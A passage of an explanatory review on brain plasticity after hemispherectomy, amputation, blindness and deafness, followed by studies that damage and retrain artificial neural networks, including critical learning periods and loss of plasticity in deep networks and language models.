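Rasmussen's encephalitis is an inflammation that usually attacks one hemisphere. The verbal scores average about 106, so by this measure one hemisphere is enough for normal verbal ability. The perceptual scores, from visual puzzles, average 85, and all six people scored lower on these than on the verbal part. Language may take priority when one hemisphere has to do everything, but the illness and the right hemisphere's usual role in spatial tasks could also explain the gap.

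Both people who lost the left hemisphere had strokes around birth, years before their operations at six and eight. Their language had therefore probably already developed in the right hemisphere, and the surgeons may have removed a hemisphere that contributed little to it. Scans before surgery could have shown whether this was the case. In 2019, Caltech's *patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections* reported that the team hoped to follow children from before the operation. It also described the adults as people with "optimal outcomes", so their scores don't represent typical patients.

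Kliemann and colleagues scanned the six while they rested, to see which parts of the cortex had activity that rose and fell together. In healthy people, these parts form seven networks. The same networks appeared in the single hemispheres, and the connections within them were about as strong as in 1,482 healthy people. Connections between different networks were unusually strong, above the 95th percentile in four of the six. The researchers suggest that this might help the remaining hemisphere compensate, although in their own preliminary data these connections were strongest in those who had the most cognitive difficulty.

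Later studies give more reasons for doubt. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same increase across all seven networks in a man whose hemisphere surgeons had disconnected in middle age, so the increase does not depend on having a child's brain. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere of people after hemispherotomy*, found that one of the standard networks was still active in the disconnected hemisphere. The conference abstract *intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere after hemispherotomy* reports stronger connections between networks in the disconnected hemisphere than in the working one. A disconnected hemisphere is very unlikely to be helping the person think, so neither normal networks nor stronger connections between them are good evidence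 of a recovered function.

Recognising words and faces is a more direct test, because the left hemisphere is usually better at words and the right at faces. Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues tested people who had had one hemisphere removed at an average age of five and a half. The researchers told Pitt Med's *Overheard* that patients scored about 80% on both words and faces, whichever hemisphere remained. Each hemisphere can therefore do both tasks, but guessing can raise scores, so 80% does not mean 80% of normal ability.

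Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, put the average in earlier studies at about 85%, significantly below the average for healthy people. They then looked for the cause of this gap in nine people who had lost the visual recognition areas on one side as children. Activity in a face area falls when someone sees the same face repeatedly, but stays higher when the faces differ. The size of this drop indicates how well the area tells faces apart. The drop was normal in the patients' intact hemisphere, as were the responses to objects and words. But the patients were less accurate than the comparison groups at recognising faces and objects, though not words.

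The surviving areas seem to have kept their usual functions without taking over those of the missing half. Normal performance on faces and objects may require both sides, or the remaining side may have a fault that brain scans are too coarse to detect. Granovetter and colleagues included 12 patients who had epilepsy surgery elsewhere in the brain, which helps separate the effects of losing this tissue from those of epilepsy and surgery in general.

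Recovery of movement and vision is more clearly limited. People who lose a hemisphere usually have weakness on the opposite side of the body and cannot see one half of their visual field, though Kliemann and colleagues note that these abilities sometimes recover partly. The matching area in the remaining hemisphere is a poor substitute for the lost one. For example, the right visual cortex receives signals about the left half of the scene, so it has little information about the right half, which people can no longer see after losing the left hemisphere.

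### Is earlier damage better?

Damage to the left hemisphere at birth clearly affects language less than similar damage in adulthood, but the groups differ in more than age. Newport's participants had at least nine years to develop their language, while studies of aphasia often follow patients for a year or two. The adults' brains had also spent decades processing language mainly on the left. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a young brain's flexibility from the effects of the time available or of having already learned a language.

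Early injury is also not an advantage for every ability. *Structural networking of the developing brain* describes research on children with one-sided strokes, in which earlier strokes were associated with weaker overall cognitive abilities, though the relationship with age was not a simple one. In Kliemann's group, the person who had surgery at three months had the lowest scores, and the person who had it at 11 years had the highest verbal score. Six people with different illnesses cannot establish a trend, and the person who had surgery at 11 lost the right hemisphere, so their language probably did not have to move to the other side.

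Wang and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the cerebellum reverses the usual pattern, causing more severe and longer-lasting language problems when it happens earlier. One possible reason is that the cerebellum helps children learn language but matters less once they know it, much as rats need motor cortex to learn the lever-press routine but not to perform it. The left-hemisphere language areas are more like the visual cortex of Lashley's rats, since a child can learn language without them but an adult who learned with them depends on them.

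## People who lost a limb or a sense

A person who loses a hand keeps the part of the brain that used to receive its signals. Scans of adults before and after an amputation contradict neuroscientists' long-held view that this tissue becomes unused and other parts of the body take it over. They had described the visual cortex of blind people and the auditory cortex of deaf people in much the same way. It is harder to tell whether this view is right for people born blind or without a hand.

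### The face in the hand area

Touch signals arrive in a strip of cortex that forms a map of the body, with the hand's area between those of the arm and the face. In *Somatosensory Cortical Map Changes Following Digit Amputation in Adult Monkeys* (1984), Merzenich, Nelson and colleagues used fine electrodes to map the hand area of owl monkeys two to eight months after amputating one or two fingers. Neurons in a missing finger's area now responded to touch on the fingers next to it.

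Changes like these extended only one or two millimetres, about as far as a single fibre from the thalamus branches, and researchers thought this was the limit. *Massive cortical reorganization after sensory deafferentation in adult macaques* (Pons et al., 1991) then reported changes about ten times as large in monkeys that had lost feeling in an arm long before. Touching the chin activated the hand area of the cortex. Signals from the hand and the face normally reach the cortex by separate routes, and very few fibres cross the border between the two areas, so the face seemed to have gained an entirely new connection.

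Brain scans of human amputees appeared to show the lip area taking over the missing hand's area. In some amputees, the lip area lay about 15 mm closer to the missing hand's area than expected. Amputees with a larger shift tended to have more phantom pain, which feels as if it comes from the missing limb, and many researchers concluded that the takeover caused the pain.

In later experiments on monkeys, which Makin and Krakauer review, silencing the hand's relay station in the brainstem abolished the face responses in the hand area, but silencing the face's own area of cortex did not. The face signals were therefore joining the hand's usual route below the cortex. Makin and Krakauer add that the hand area of people with two hands already carries some information about the face, so the input was not new. This last inference is less secure because it relies on comparing scans of people moving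 their faces with recordings of monkeys' responses to touch.

The human studies had also measured distances in the cortex as straight lines through its folds, which understates distances along its surface. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) measured along the unfolded surface instead. In 17 amputees, the lip area had shifted towards the missing hand's area by an average of 7.8 mm, compared with the other side of the brain. But the lip and phantom hand areas were still 59 mm apart, compared with 63 mm between the lip and hand areas in people with both arms. Individual shifts ranged from 33 mm towards the hand area to 20 mm away from it, and were not significantly related to phantom pain.

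### How a map can create a takeover

"Winner-takes-all" maps give each point a single label, which is especially misleading after an amputation. For example, a point in the index finger's territory might also respond weakly to the fingers on either side.

| | Response to thumb | Response to index finger | Response to middle finger | Label on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before losing the index finger | 4 | 10 | 6 | Index finger |
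| After losing it | 4 | No finger to test | 6 | Middle finger |

The middle finger appears to have taken over, although the response to it has not changed.

Wesselink, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Malleability of the cortical hand map following a finger nerve block*, showed this in real data. They numbed volunteers' index fingers with an injection. The volunteers could no longer feel which way a set of ridges ran, but the researchers could still touch the finger and measure the brain's response. When they left the index finger out of the map, the neighbouring fingers seemed to have taken over its area. The same thing happened when they left it out of the map from a day without an injection. When they left it out of both maps, the injection made no significant difference.

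The numbing made the other fingers' territories across the hand area about 22% less selective for their own finger, though it did not cause a takeover. The experiment lasted only hours, while Merzenich's monkeys had months to change. In monkeys with a cut hand nerve, neurons responded to new patches of skin almost immediately, probably through existing connections, but took weeks to months to form an orderly map. Makin and Krakauer accept that some such changes are genuine and attribute them to adjustments in the strength of existing inputs.

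### Three people before and after losing an arm

Researchers can test the missing hand's brain area more directly by asking amputees to move the phantom hand. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* (Wesselink, van den Heiligenberg et al., 2019) reports this test in 18 people who had lost a hand an average of 18 years earlier. In a typical hand area, neighbouring fingers produce more similar patterns of activity than distant ones. The amputees' pattern of similarities correlated with the typical one at 0.75 on average, which was not significantly different from the result for people with both hands. The correlation was 0.83 in three amputees who had little or no phantom sensation.

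These comparisons between people can't show whether an amputee's map is the same as before the amputation. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, therefore looked for people who were about to lose an arm. Over seven years they found 18 candidates, scanned six before surgery and completed the study with three. Those three were scanned twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. One was scanned again at 18 months and another at five years. Sixteen people with both arms had four scans over a similar six-month period.

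In the scanner, the participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the amputation, they attempted the same finger movements with their phantom fingers. Muscles in the stump contracted during these attempts, and the hand area responded more than it did to imagined movement, so the participants were not just imagining the movements.

| Reason for amputation | Last scan | Correlation of each finger's activity before and six months after | Accuracy in telling phantom fingers apart at last scan |
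|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed blood vessels | 18 months | 0.68 to 0.90 | 90% |
| Slow-growing tumour | 5 years | 0.80 to 0.85 | 67% |
| Syndrome causing repeated fractures | 6 months | 0.88 to 0.91 | 89% |

The correlations compare activity point by point, and all fell within the range of people with both arms. The last column gives the accuracy of a program trained to tell pairs of fingers apart in scans from before or after the amputation, then tested on scans from the other period. It scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so the phantom fingers still produced recognisably the same patterns as the real ones.

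To look for movement of the map, Schone and colleagues divided the touch strip into 49 numbered segments and calculated a centre of gravity for each body part:

centre = sum of (segment number × activity) / sum of activity

If segments 20, 21 and 22 have activity of 1, 2 and 1, the centre is (20 × 1 + 21 × 2 + 22 × 1) / 4 = 21. At six months, the centres for the hand, each finger and the lips had moved no more than they did in people with both arms. A centre can stay still while activity spreads equally in both directions, so Schone and colleagues also measured lip activity inside the hand area, which was normal at every participant's last scan. Yet when they left the phantom hand out of a winner-takes-all map of the same data, the lips seemed to have taken over the hand area.

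Some things may have changed, because the fingers were harder to tell apart in two participants' last scans than before surgery. Schone and colleagues suggest that the long gaps between scans caused this, but they had no five-year scans of people with both arms for comparison. The participant with the tumour also had poor control of the fingers before the operation.

Three people are enough to refute the claim that losing an arm always triggers a large-scale takeover, especially since their illnesses and operations differed, but too few to show how often one happens. If one amputee in five had a takeover, a sample of three would contain none about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Small changes could also go undetected, because one person's result must differ from the average of 16 others by about 2.2 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Schone and colleagues partly made up for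 this with scans of 26 people who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier. Their hand and lip areas were in similar positions to those of the three, which makes a slow takeover over decades unlikely.

All three participants had vivid phantom hands that they could move, so they may not represent amputees who feel no phantom hand. A brain area could also keep its original map while showing new activity. *Does Ipsilateral Remapping Following Hand Loss Impact Motor Control* reports that amputees' remaining hand activates the missing hand's brain area more as finger tasks get harder, but without noticeable improvement in performance.

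The older theory still has supporters. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* (2026) describes two patients with phantom pain in whom the motor cortex area for the stump was enlarged. Magnetic stimulation brought these areas closer to normal as the pain eased. This is weak evidence that the enlarged areas caused the pain, because there were only two patients and no maps of their motor cortex from before the amputations.

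### Reading Braille with the visual cortex

Reading Braille by touch activates blind people's primary visual cortex, which in sighted people is the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Sadato and colleagues (1998) describe this result from their own earlier scans. In *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans*, Cohen and colleagues (1997) tested whether reading depends on this activity by disrupting the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. People blind from an early age made errors in reading Braille, but sighted people reading raised Roman letters by touch did not.

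According to *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007), single magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made some blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingers, while sighted people saw flashes. One skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, suddenly lost the ability to read Braille after damage to the visual cortex on both sides.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that the primary visual cortex had become a touch area. Magnetic pulses disrupted Braille reading more when applied over the visual cortex than over the hand's touch area, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. The effects of repeated pulses also spread to other regions. And pulses over the visual cortex impair blind people's understanding of word meanings too, so the Braille errors may have been failures of language. The patient with brain damage is evidence against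 the objection about spreading, because that patient lost the ability to read Braille without any pulses. But this loss does not show whether the damaged tissue had handled touch or words.

Makin and Krakauer also argue that most non-visual responses in blind people occur in higher visual areas, which still process the same categories as in sighted people. For example, an area that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel models of hands. Sighted people who learn Braille activate the "visual" word area when they read it by touch. These areas may always have processed information about bodies or words, whichever sense supplied it.

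Children as old as 12 can see something as soon as surgeons remove the dense cataracts they were born with. They even experience the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. These results suggest that other functions had not taken over the visual cortex, though some light may have passed through the cataracts and helped it to develop.

### Deaf cats and cochlear implants

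Researchers can test deaf cats more precisely, by cooling a small area of cortex until it stops working and then warming it again. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating objects at the edge of their vision and at detecting motion. Cooling certain higher auditory areas reduced the deaf cats' performance on these tasks to the level of hearing cats.

In another experiment, researchers deafened three cats soon after birth and later tested how well they turned towards lights. The table shows the results for the side opposite the cooled area.

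| Area cooled | Hearing cats | Deaf cats |
|---|---|---|
| Higher auditory area that helps locate sounds | Could not locate sounds well; vision normal | Could hardly locate lights |
| Visual area | Could not locate lights well; hearing normal | Could not locate lights well |
| Primary auditory cortex | Could not locate sounds well | Vision normal |

The first row is among the strongest evidence for a takeover. The deaf cats' vision had come to depend on an auditory area that hearing cats can lose without any harm to their vision. Makin and Krakauer reply that the area still does its original job of working out where something is, and that some of its neurons respond to light even in hearing cats. The other rows support their view. The deaf cats still needed their visual area, so the auditory area had not replaced it, and the primary auditory cortex had not taken on this visual task.

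Even in adult cats deaf from birth, a higher auditory area responded to cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, about as well as it did in hearing cats. More of the area's neurons responded to light than in hearing cats, but far fewer responded to light than to the implant. These recordings do not show that the cats could make sense of what they heard. Deaf children benefit most when they receive implants before their first birthday, but children older than seven can also gain useful hearing.

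### Latent capacity or a new computation?

Makin and Krakauer give the same explanation for all these cases as for the whisker mice and the rewired ferrets. They argue that the brain, at any age, strengthens weak inputs and uses computations that an area could already perform.

They extend the argument to strokes. The monkeys that Nudo's team did not retrain also regained their dexterity, even though their hand maps shrank, so recovery does not require a larger map. Two other monkeys lost the entire hand area of motor cortex and largely recovered over several months. Silencing the rest of their motor cortex did not bring the impairment back, but disabling the premotor areas in front of it did. Those areas also control the hand in healthy monkeys, so the recovered monkeys had apparently come to rely on a second route that already existed.

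Any area that ends up performing a function must have had the capacity to acquire it, so if "latent capacity" includes everything an area could learn, no result could count against the theory. To test it, researchers need to measure what an area does before the loss, or in people without the loss, and predict from that what it can do afterwards.

Language in people born blind is difficult to explain on Makin and Krakauer's account. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind responds more to meaningful words and to grammatically complex sentences. Blind people with stronger responses tend to do better on grammar tasks. Mathematics and tasks that require mental control also activate their visual cortex, more strongly when the tasks are harder. Similar language tasks do not activate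 the visual cortex in sighted people. Xiao and colleagues argue that stronger existing inputs are not enough to explain these responses.

Language, control and memory engage partly different regions of the visual cortex. The extra attention that harder tasks demand might raise activity in many areas, but a general rise would not produce this pattern. Magnetic pulses impaired blind people's understanding of words, which suggests that at least some of this activity matters to behaviour. It is still unclear what the visual cortex computes. Xiao and colleagues accept the three criteria as a reasonable standard for reorganisation in the strict sense, and do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. They also report that in people born without eyes, connections among the early visual areas still follow the layout of the visual field.

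These effects are stronger in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults for spoken language, mathematics and locating sounds, as expected if the young cortex is especially flexible. But both groups show broadly similar changes in how higher visual areas respond to categories of sound, so the age at which someone goes blind matters more for some functions than others.

People born without a hand also differ from amputees. They have no distinct patterns for the fingers of the missing hand, and in 13 of them, the correlation with the typical hand pattern was only 0.29. However, *Moving a missing hand* (2024) found that children born without a hand can produce the muscle patterns of hand grasps in what remains of the arm, so some control of a hand may develop even in people who never had one.

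People born without a hand also have different brain maps of other body parts. *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* (Tucciarelli, Bird and colleagues, 2026) used gentle vibrations to map the touch strip in 16 children aged five to seven and 16 adults, all born without one hand. The missing hand's area responded more than usual to the arm and lower face. The areas for the arm, face, torso, leg and foot had all shifted towards it but kept their normal order. Most of these changes were already present in the children, even though they used their legs, feet and torso to handle objects far more than the adults did.

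Tucciarelli and colleagues reproduced the shifts in a simulation in which each neuron keeps its average activity constant. Suppose a neuron normally receives 8 units of input from the hand and 2 from the arm. If the hand's input disappears, the neuron multiplies its remaining weights by five, so the arm alone supplies 10 units. This requires no new connections or computations, which fits Makin and Krakauer's account. The simulation shows only that such a rule could produce the shifts. It also doesn't explain why adults who lose an arm show so little change. Perhaps the commands they send to the phantom hand keep the hand's brain area active.

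Some people with malformed arms use their feet for tasks that others do by hand, and their brains come closer to showing reorganisation. *The importance of brain mapping for rehabilitation in birth nonprogressive neuromuscular diseases* (2024) describes a second foot area in their motor cortex, far from the usual one and overlapping the hand area. In people born without a hand, magnetic pulses over the missing hand's area can activate foot muscles, an output that adult amputees are not known to develop. To establish that skilled foot use depends on the second foot area, researchers would have to disrupt that area and see whether foot movements became clumsier.

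Children's sensation may also change in ways that adults' cannot. When the nerves to an arm are damaged beyond repair, surgeons can connect nerves from the chest to the arm. *Somatosensory Misalignment* (2026) cites a study of 176 such patients. Only three of them came to feel touch entirely on the arm and no longer on the chest. They had their operations at ages three, four and eight.

### Losing an input and losing the tissue

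An amputation removes the signals from a limb but leaves the brain tissue that processed them. Similarly, holding x at zero in the small network that computes 2x makes the output zero but leaves the weights intact, so the network gives the correct answer again as soon as x is restored. By contrast, the network needed retraining after it lost a unit.

Restoring a lost input can work quickly even after years. Touching an amputee's transplanted hand activates the original hand area about as strongly as touch does in people who never lost a hand. An input may also partly return by itself. In *The reactivation of somatosensory cortex and behavioral recovery after sensory loss*, Qi, Kaas and Reed (2014) cut the main touch fibres from one hand in monkeys' spinal cords, which completely silenced the hand's area in the primary touch cortex. The monkeys made more mistakes when picking up food and began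 turning the hand over to check that they were holding it. Their hand use soon improved, and the silent cortex, which had survived, became active again as the remaining signals reached it.

After a stroke, the signals may still arrive, but the tissue that used them is gone. A patient also needs the lost function back, whereas an amputee's brain already has a working area for the face and gains nothing obvious from a second one. The stable brain maps of adult amputees are therefore poor evidence about what surviving tissue can learn after a stroke.

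The distinction is less clear early in life, because inputs help build the tissue that processes them. That is why opening the closed eye of Hubel and Wiesel's kittens did not restore normal sight.

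## Damaging and retraining small artificial networks

Researchers can choose exactly which connections to destroy in an artificial network, and they can save a copy of the damaged network so that they can retrain it in several ways. They can also choose how to damage each unit. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares holding a unit's output at zero with replacing its weights with random numbers. Both methods erase what the unit contributed, but a unit with random weights could in principle learn again.

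Psychologists have damaged and retrained small networks to study reading disorders. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph point out that traditional models of these disorders are useful for diagnosing what has gone wrong but poorly suited to studying recovery, whereas networks can learn.

### Teaching a damaged network to read

In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) damaged a network that linked the spellings of 40 short words to their meanings. The network was a version of one that Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice had built, with each meaning represented as a pattern of 68 features. Signals passed from letter units through intermediate units to meaning units, which produced a rough version of the meaning. A loop through "clean-up" units then refined it. Before the damage, the network read all 40 words correctly.

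Plaut removed either 30% of the connections leaving the letter units or 50% of those from the clean-up units to the meaning units. Both lesions lowered accuracy to about 20%. He then retrained the network on half of the 40 words for 50 passes and tested it on both halves. He reset the network to its lesioned state and repeated the experiment with the halves swapped, then did the same with all 40 words. The table shows averages over 20 different lesions at each site.

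| | Lesion in the clean-up loop | Lesion near the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Passes needed to exceed 90% on practised words | Under 20 | Over 40 |
| Accuracy on unpractised words | Rose from 20% to 68% | Did not improve |
| Retraining on all 40 words | Full recovery after 50 passes | Slower and more erratic |

The improvement on unpractised words is surprising because a word's spelling gives almost no clue to its meaning. Knowing what "cat" means does not help anyone work out what "cot" means. A new network trained on 20 of the words could not work out the meanings of the other 20, so the damaged network must have kept some knowledge of them. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* distinguishes this recovery, which depends on earlier learning, from generalisation, which does not. It reports that networks with hidden units can recover in this way without generalising.

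Plaut attributes the difference between the two sites to what their connections do. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a correction that helps with "cat" will probably help with "dog". The connections from the letters must treat "cat" and "cot" differently although the words look alike, so a correction for one word is no guide to the correction for another. Damage to the connections between the intermediate and meaning units had an effect between the two, with unpractised words improving 24% as much as practised ones, compared with 61% after damage to the clean-up loop.

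Two networks with the same score after damage can therefore have very different prospects for recovery, and the same may be true of patients. Plaut describes EE, who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a fall injured his brain. EE practised 12 of 24 words containing "ough", using pictures as reminders. His score rose from 4 to 12 on the practised words and from 1 to 7 on the others. His reading was stable before and after the therapy, so he was not simply improving with time. Other patients have improved only on the words they practised. Plaut suggests that their damage is closer to the letters and EE's is closer to the meanings, but researchers would need to confirm this with evidence other than whether improvement spread to unpractised words.

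Plaut next asked which words a therapist should choose. He made up 100 words whose meanings were all variations on one pattern, as the meanings of bird names might be. Half were close to the pattern, like "robin", and half were further from it, like "penguin". After damaging the network, he retrained it on some of the typical words or some of the atypical ones. Retraining on atypical words helped the unpractised words more, mainly because retraining on typical words made the network worse at the unpractised atypical ones.

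The reason can be pictured on a map, with typical words near the centre and atypical ones scattered around the edge. The average position of the atypical words is close to the centre, so a correction that suits them on average also roughly suits the typical words. The average position of the typical words, however, is far from every atypical word. This suggests that therapists should use atypical examples, although the network learned only one invented category. Plaut's longer paper of the same name (1996) also simulates how the network's errors change as it recovers, and uses the results to narrow down explanations of recovery in similar patients.

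### Sudden and gradual damage

Plaut removed the connections all at once, as a stroke does. A slow-growing tumour destroys tissue gradually, and people sometimes cope better with a large one than with a smaller stroke. In *Modeling spatio-temporal dynamics of network damage and network recovery*, Saeedghalati and Abbassian (2015) looked for the same difference in two simple networks.

The first network had three layers of 500 units and had learned to produce a particular output pattern. Saeedghalati and Abbassian removed neighbouring units from the middle layer, all at once or one at a time, while the network continued to learn. They measured disability by counting the output units in the wrong state. Errors peaked at a lower number when the damage was gradual, and a large gradual lesion could produce a lower peak than a smaller sudden one.

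A network can accumulate fewer errors when it loses units gradually than when it loses them all at once, because it can retrain between losses. Suppose each lost unit causes four errors and the network can correct three of them before it loses the next unit. Losing ten units at once causes 40 errors. If the network loses them one at a time, nine errors remain before the tenth loss, which raises the total to its peak of 13.

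When the learning rate was constant, the network began to recover steadily after both kinds of damage, so a lower peak in errors did not by itself mean a better final result. Saeedghalati and Abbassian then made the learning rate fall as errors increased, until learning almost stopped at 35 errors. Under this rule, removing 30 units at once pushed the network past the limit and it did not recover, while removing them slowly kept it below the limit and it recovered. Sudden damage was therefore permanent only because they had assumed that severe disability stops learning. They based this assumption on the memory problems that can follow a blow to the head, but they also cite animal studies in which damage made the rest of the brain more changeable.

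Their second network had 100 neurons that gained or lost connections until each fired at a moderate rate. Slow damage again disturbed the network less, but it recovered at about the same time regardless of how fast the damage was, because neurons further from their usual rate changed their connections faster. The network had no task to perform, so it recovered normal activity rather than a function.

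*Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration* applied progressive damage to larger networks that recognise objects. As the damage grew, their accuracy declined more smoothly with retraining than without it. A network that had already been heavily pruned recovered about as well, so this kind of recovery may not need a large surplus of connections.

### What retraining is allowed to change

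Recovery also depends on which of the surviving parts can change. In *Wave-based Neuromorphic Circuit Networks*, Thakkar and Grbic (2026) allowed all of them to change in a simulated electrical circuit, a grid of 800 cells that computes with waves instead of digital numbers. Each cell contains a capacitor, a component that stores charge, and adjusting it affects how waves travel through the grid. Voltages at one edge represent four body measurements of a penguin. Three outputs at the opposite edge each represent a species, and the one that receives the most power is the circuit's answer.

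The trained circuit identified 99% of the test birds correctly. Thakkar and Grbic then disconnected 5% of the cells at random, and accuracy fell to 45%. One species makes up 44% of the birds in the data, so always naming that species would have scored about as well. Retraining the surviving cells restored the original accuracy. The circuit recovered completely even with a third of its area damaged.

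However, the lesions spared the cells attached to the inputs and outputs, so signals could always enter and leave the circuit. The task was also easy. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, can classify every test bird correctly, so the circuit probably had plenty of spare capacity. The training method could still be useful in real hardware, because it works from voltages measured in the circuit and would adjust for faults without anyone having to locate them. Thakkar and Grbic have so far tested it only in simulation.

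In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) allowed much less to change. They used a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, so it can retain information about earlier inputs. A side pathway, loosely modelled on the cerebellum, received this activity along with the input and sent back an adjustment at every step. The network received strings of ones and zeros. One task was to determine whether the last digit matched the one a set number of steps earlier. The other was to determine whether the last few digits contained an odd number of ones.

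When Voce and colleagues silenced the side pathway after training, accuracy fell by an average of 37 percentage points on the matching task and 45 on the odd-number task. The second drop left accuracy close to chance. They then retrained only the output layer, which partly restored accuracy on the harder versions of the matching task but barely improved it on the odd-number task.

An output layer can only combine the signals that reach it, which is also why the exclusive-or network could not recover after losing a hidden unit. To check what the recurrent units still represented, Voce and colleagues trained a separate classifier on their activity at one level of difficulty for each task. It scored 0.58 for matching and 0.67 for odd numbers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the information was either missing or in a form that an output layer could not use.

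Neither task requires the side pathway. Networks built without it learned both, though more slowly and with slightly shorter spans of digits (31 instead of about 35 for matching, and about 16 instead of 19 for odd numbers). These networks had extra recurrent units to make up for the missing pathway, so their success does not prove that the lesioned network could have recovered with the units it had left. Voce and colleagues could have tested this by retraining its recurrent connections, but they did not. They also trained only three networks of each kind.

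### Coming to depend on a part

A network may be able to learn without a part and yet fail if it loses that part during training. Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, reports signs of this in a network of simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses, or spikes. It had 2,000 neurons connected to one another and 40 more that carried signals straight from the input to the output. These 40 represent Von Economo neurons, large cells that one form of dementia destroys early. The network had to distinguish busy patterns of spikes from quiet ones, which is not a social task despite the paper's title.

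Keskin removed the 40 cells at different points in a training run of 50 rounds.

| When the network lost the extra cells | Networks that failed |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0 of 13 |
| After 5 rounds | 2 of 13 |
| After 10 rounds | 1 of 12 |
| After 25 rounds | 1 of 12 |
| At the end of training | 0 of 12 |

Keskin concludes that the other neurons adapt to the extra cells early in training and that losing the cells then disrupts what those neurons have learned. Too few networks were tested to establish this. If the timing made no difference, the two failures among the 26 networks in the first two rows would both be in the second row about one time in four. The first row also has unusually few failures, with none. In a larger experiment, 15 of 50 networks without the extra cells never learned, compared with one of 50 with them. At a 30% failure rate, all 13 networks in the first row would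 learn only about 1% of the time.

Individual networks provide better evidence. One reached 99.5% accuracy without ever having the extra cells. From the same starting weights, it reached only 53% when it lost the cells after five rounds, but at least 89% when it lost them after ten or more rounds. Two networks that failed without the cells in the larger experiment failed again when Keskin retrained them, so training from the same starting weights appears to give consistent results.

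Removing the cells after training made no difference to 16 of 20 networks, although accuracy in one fell from 98.9% to 62%. Keskin suggests that the cells help during training by giving error corrections a direct route that bypasses the main network. Any direct link between input and output might do the same, but Keskin did not test one for comparison.

### Early deficits that later training does not repair

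What a network learns first can also limit what it learns later, even when no part is missing. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, published in the late 2010s, Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported an effect similar to the one Hubel and Wiesel had found in kittens. Image-recognition networks that began training on blurred pictures remained less accurate than others, even after long training on sharp ones. The size of the effect depended on when the blurring began, how long it lasted and how large the network was. Training on upside-down pictures caused no lasting harm.

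An earlier version, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), reports that replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Noise contains no information about the pictures, so the network learns little that it must later undo, whereas from blurred pictures it learns that images have no fine detail. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto later found critical periods in networks whose units only multiply and add, so the effect requires neither the complexity of a brain nor units that can switch off.

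Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the blurring effect and then removed most of it by resetting the learning rate when training switched to sharp pictures. In the original set-up, the learning rate shrinks by 3% after every round of training. After 140 rounds of blurred pictures, it is about 1.4% of its starting value, so the network has to correct its early mistakes in very small steps. Much of the apparently permanent damage was therefore due to the training schedule and not to a lost ability to learn.

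Resetting the learning rate was less effective when Pawlak blurred only some categories of picture. The network then tended to confuse those categories with others, even when its overall accuracy was high.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

Long training can itself make a network worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the network has trouble with new material, not only old. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

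Another network learned to identify pictures from a set of categories that grew by five at a time. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same categories, but after 40 categories it began to fall behind. By 100, its accuracy was 5% lower.

This can happen even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained a network to make a simulated ant walk on a surface with constant friction. The network's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and most of its units became inactive.

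Dohare and colleagues prevented the problem by replacing the weights of a tiny proportion of little-used units with new random ones at each step. The networks then kept learning for as long as the experiments lasted. A lesion that scrambles a unit's weights does the same thing, but here the change brought units that were contributing little back into use. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

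Many of these experiments changed the task abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that gradual changes cause less loss of plasticity. Blending each task into the next reduced the loss even when the tasks were quite different.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in a repeating sequence. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it improved.

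The two smallest models became slower to learn Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights began to slow down only after the seventh. The largest model at first learned Vietnamese faster as its training continued, then began to slow down too. Doubling a model's size delayed the slowdown, but by less than a factor of two. Plasticity also fell in models that trained on a constant mixture of languages. Resetting the learning rate, as Pawlak did, would probably not have prevented the loss of plasticity, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had already reset it for every new language.

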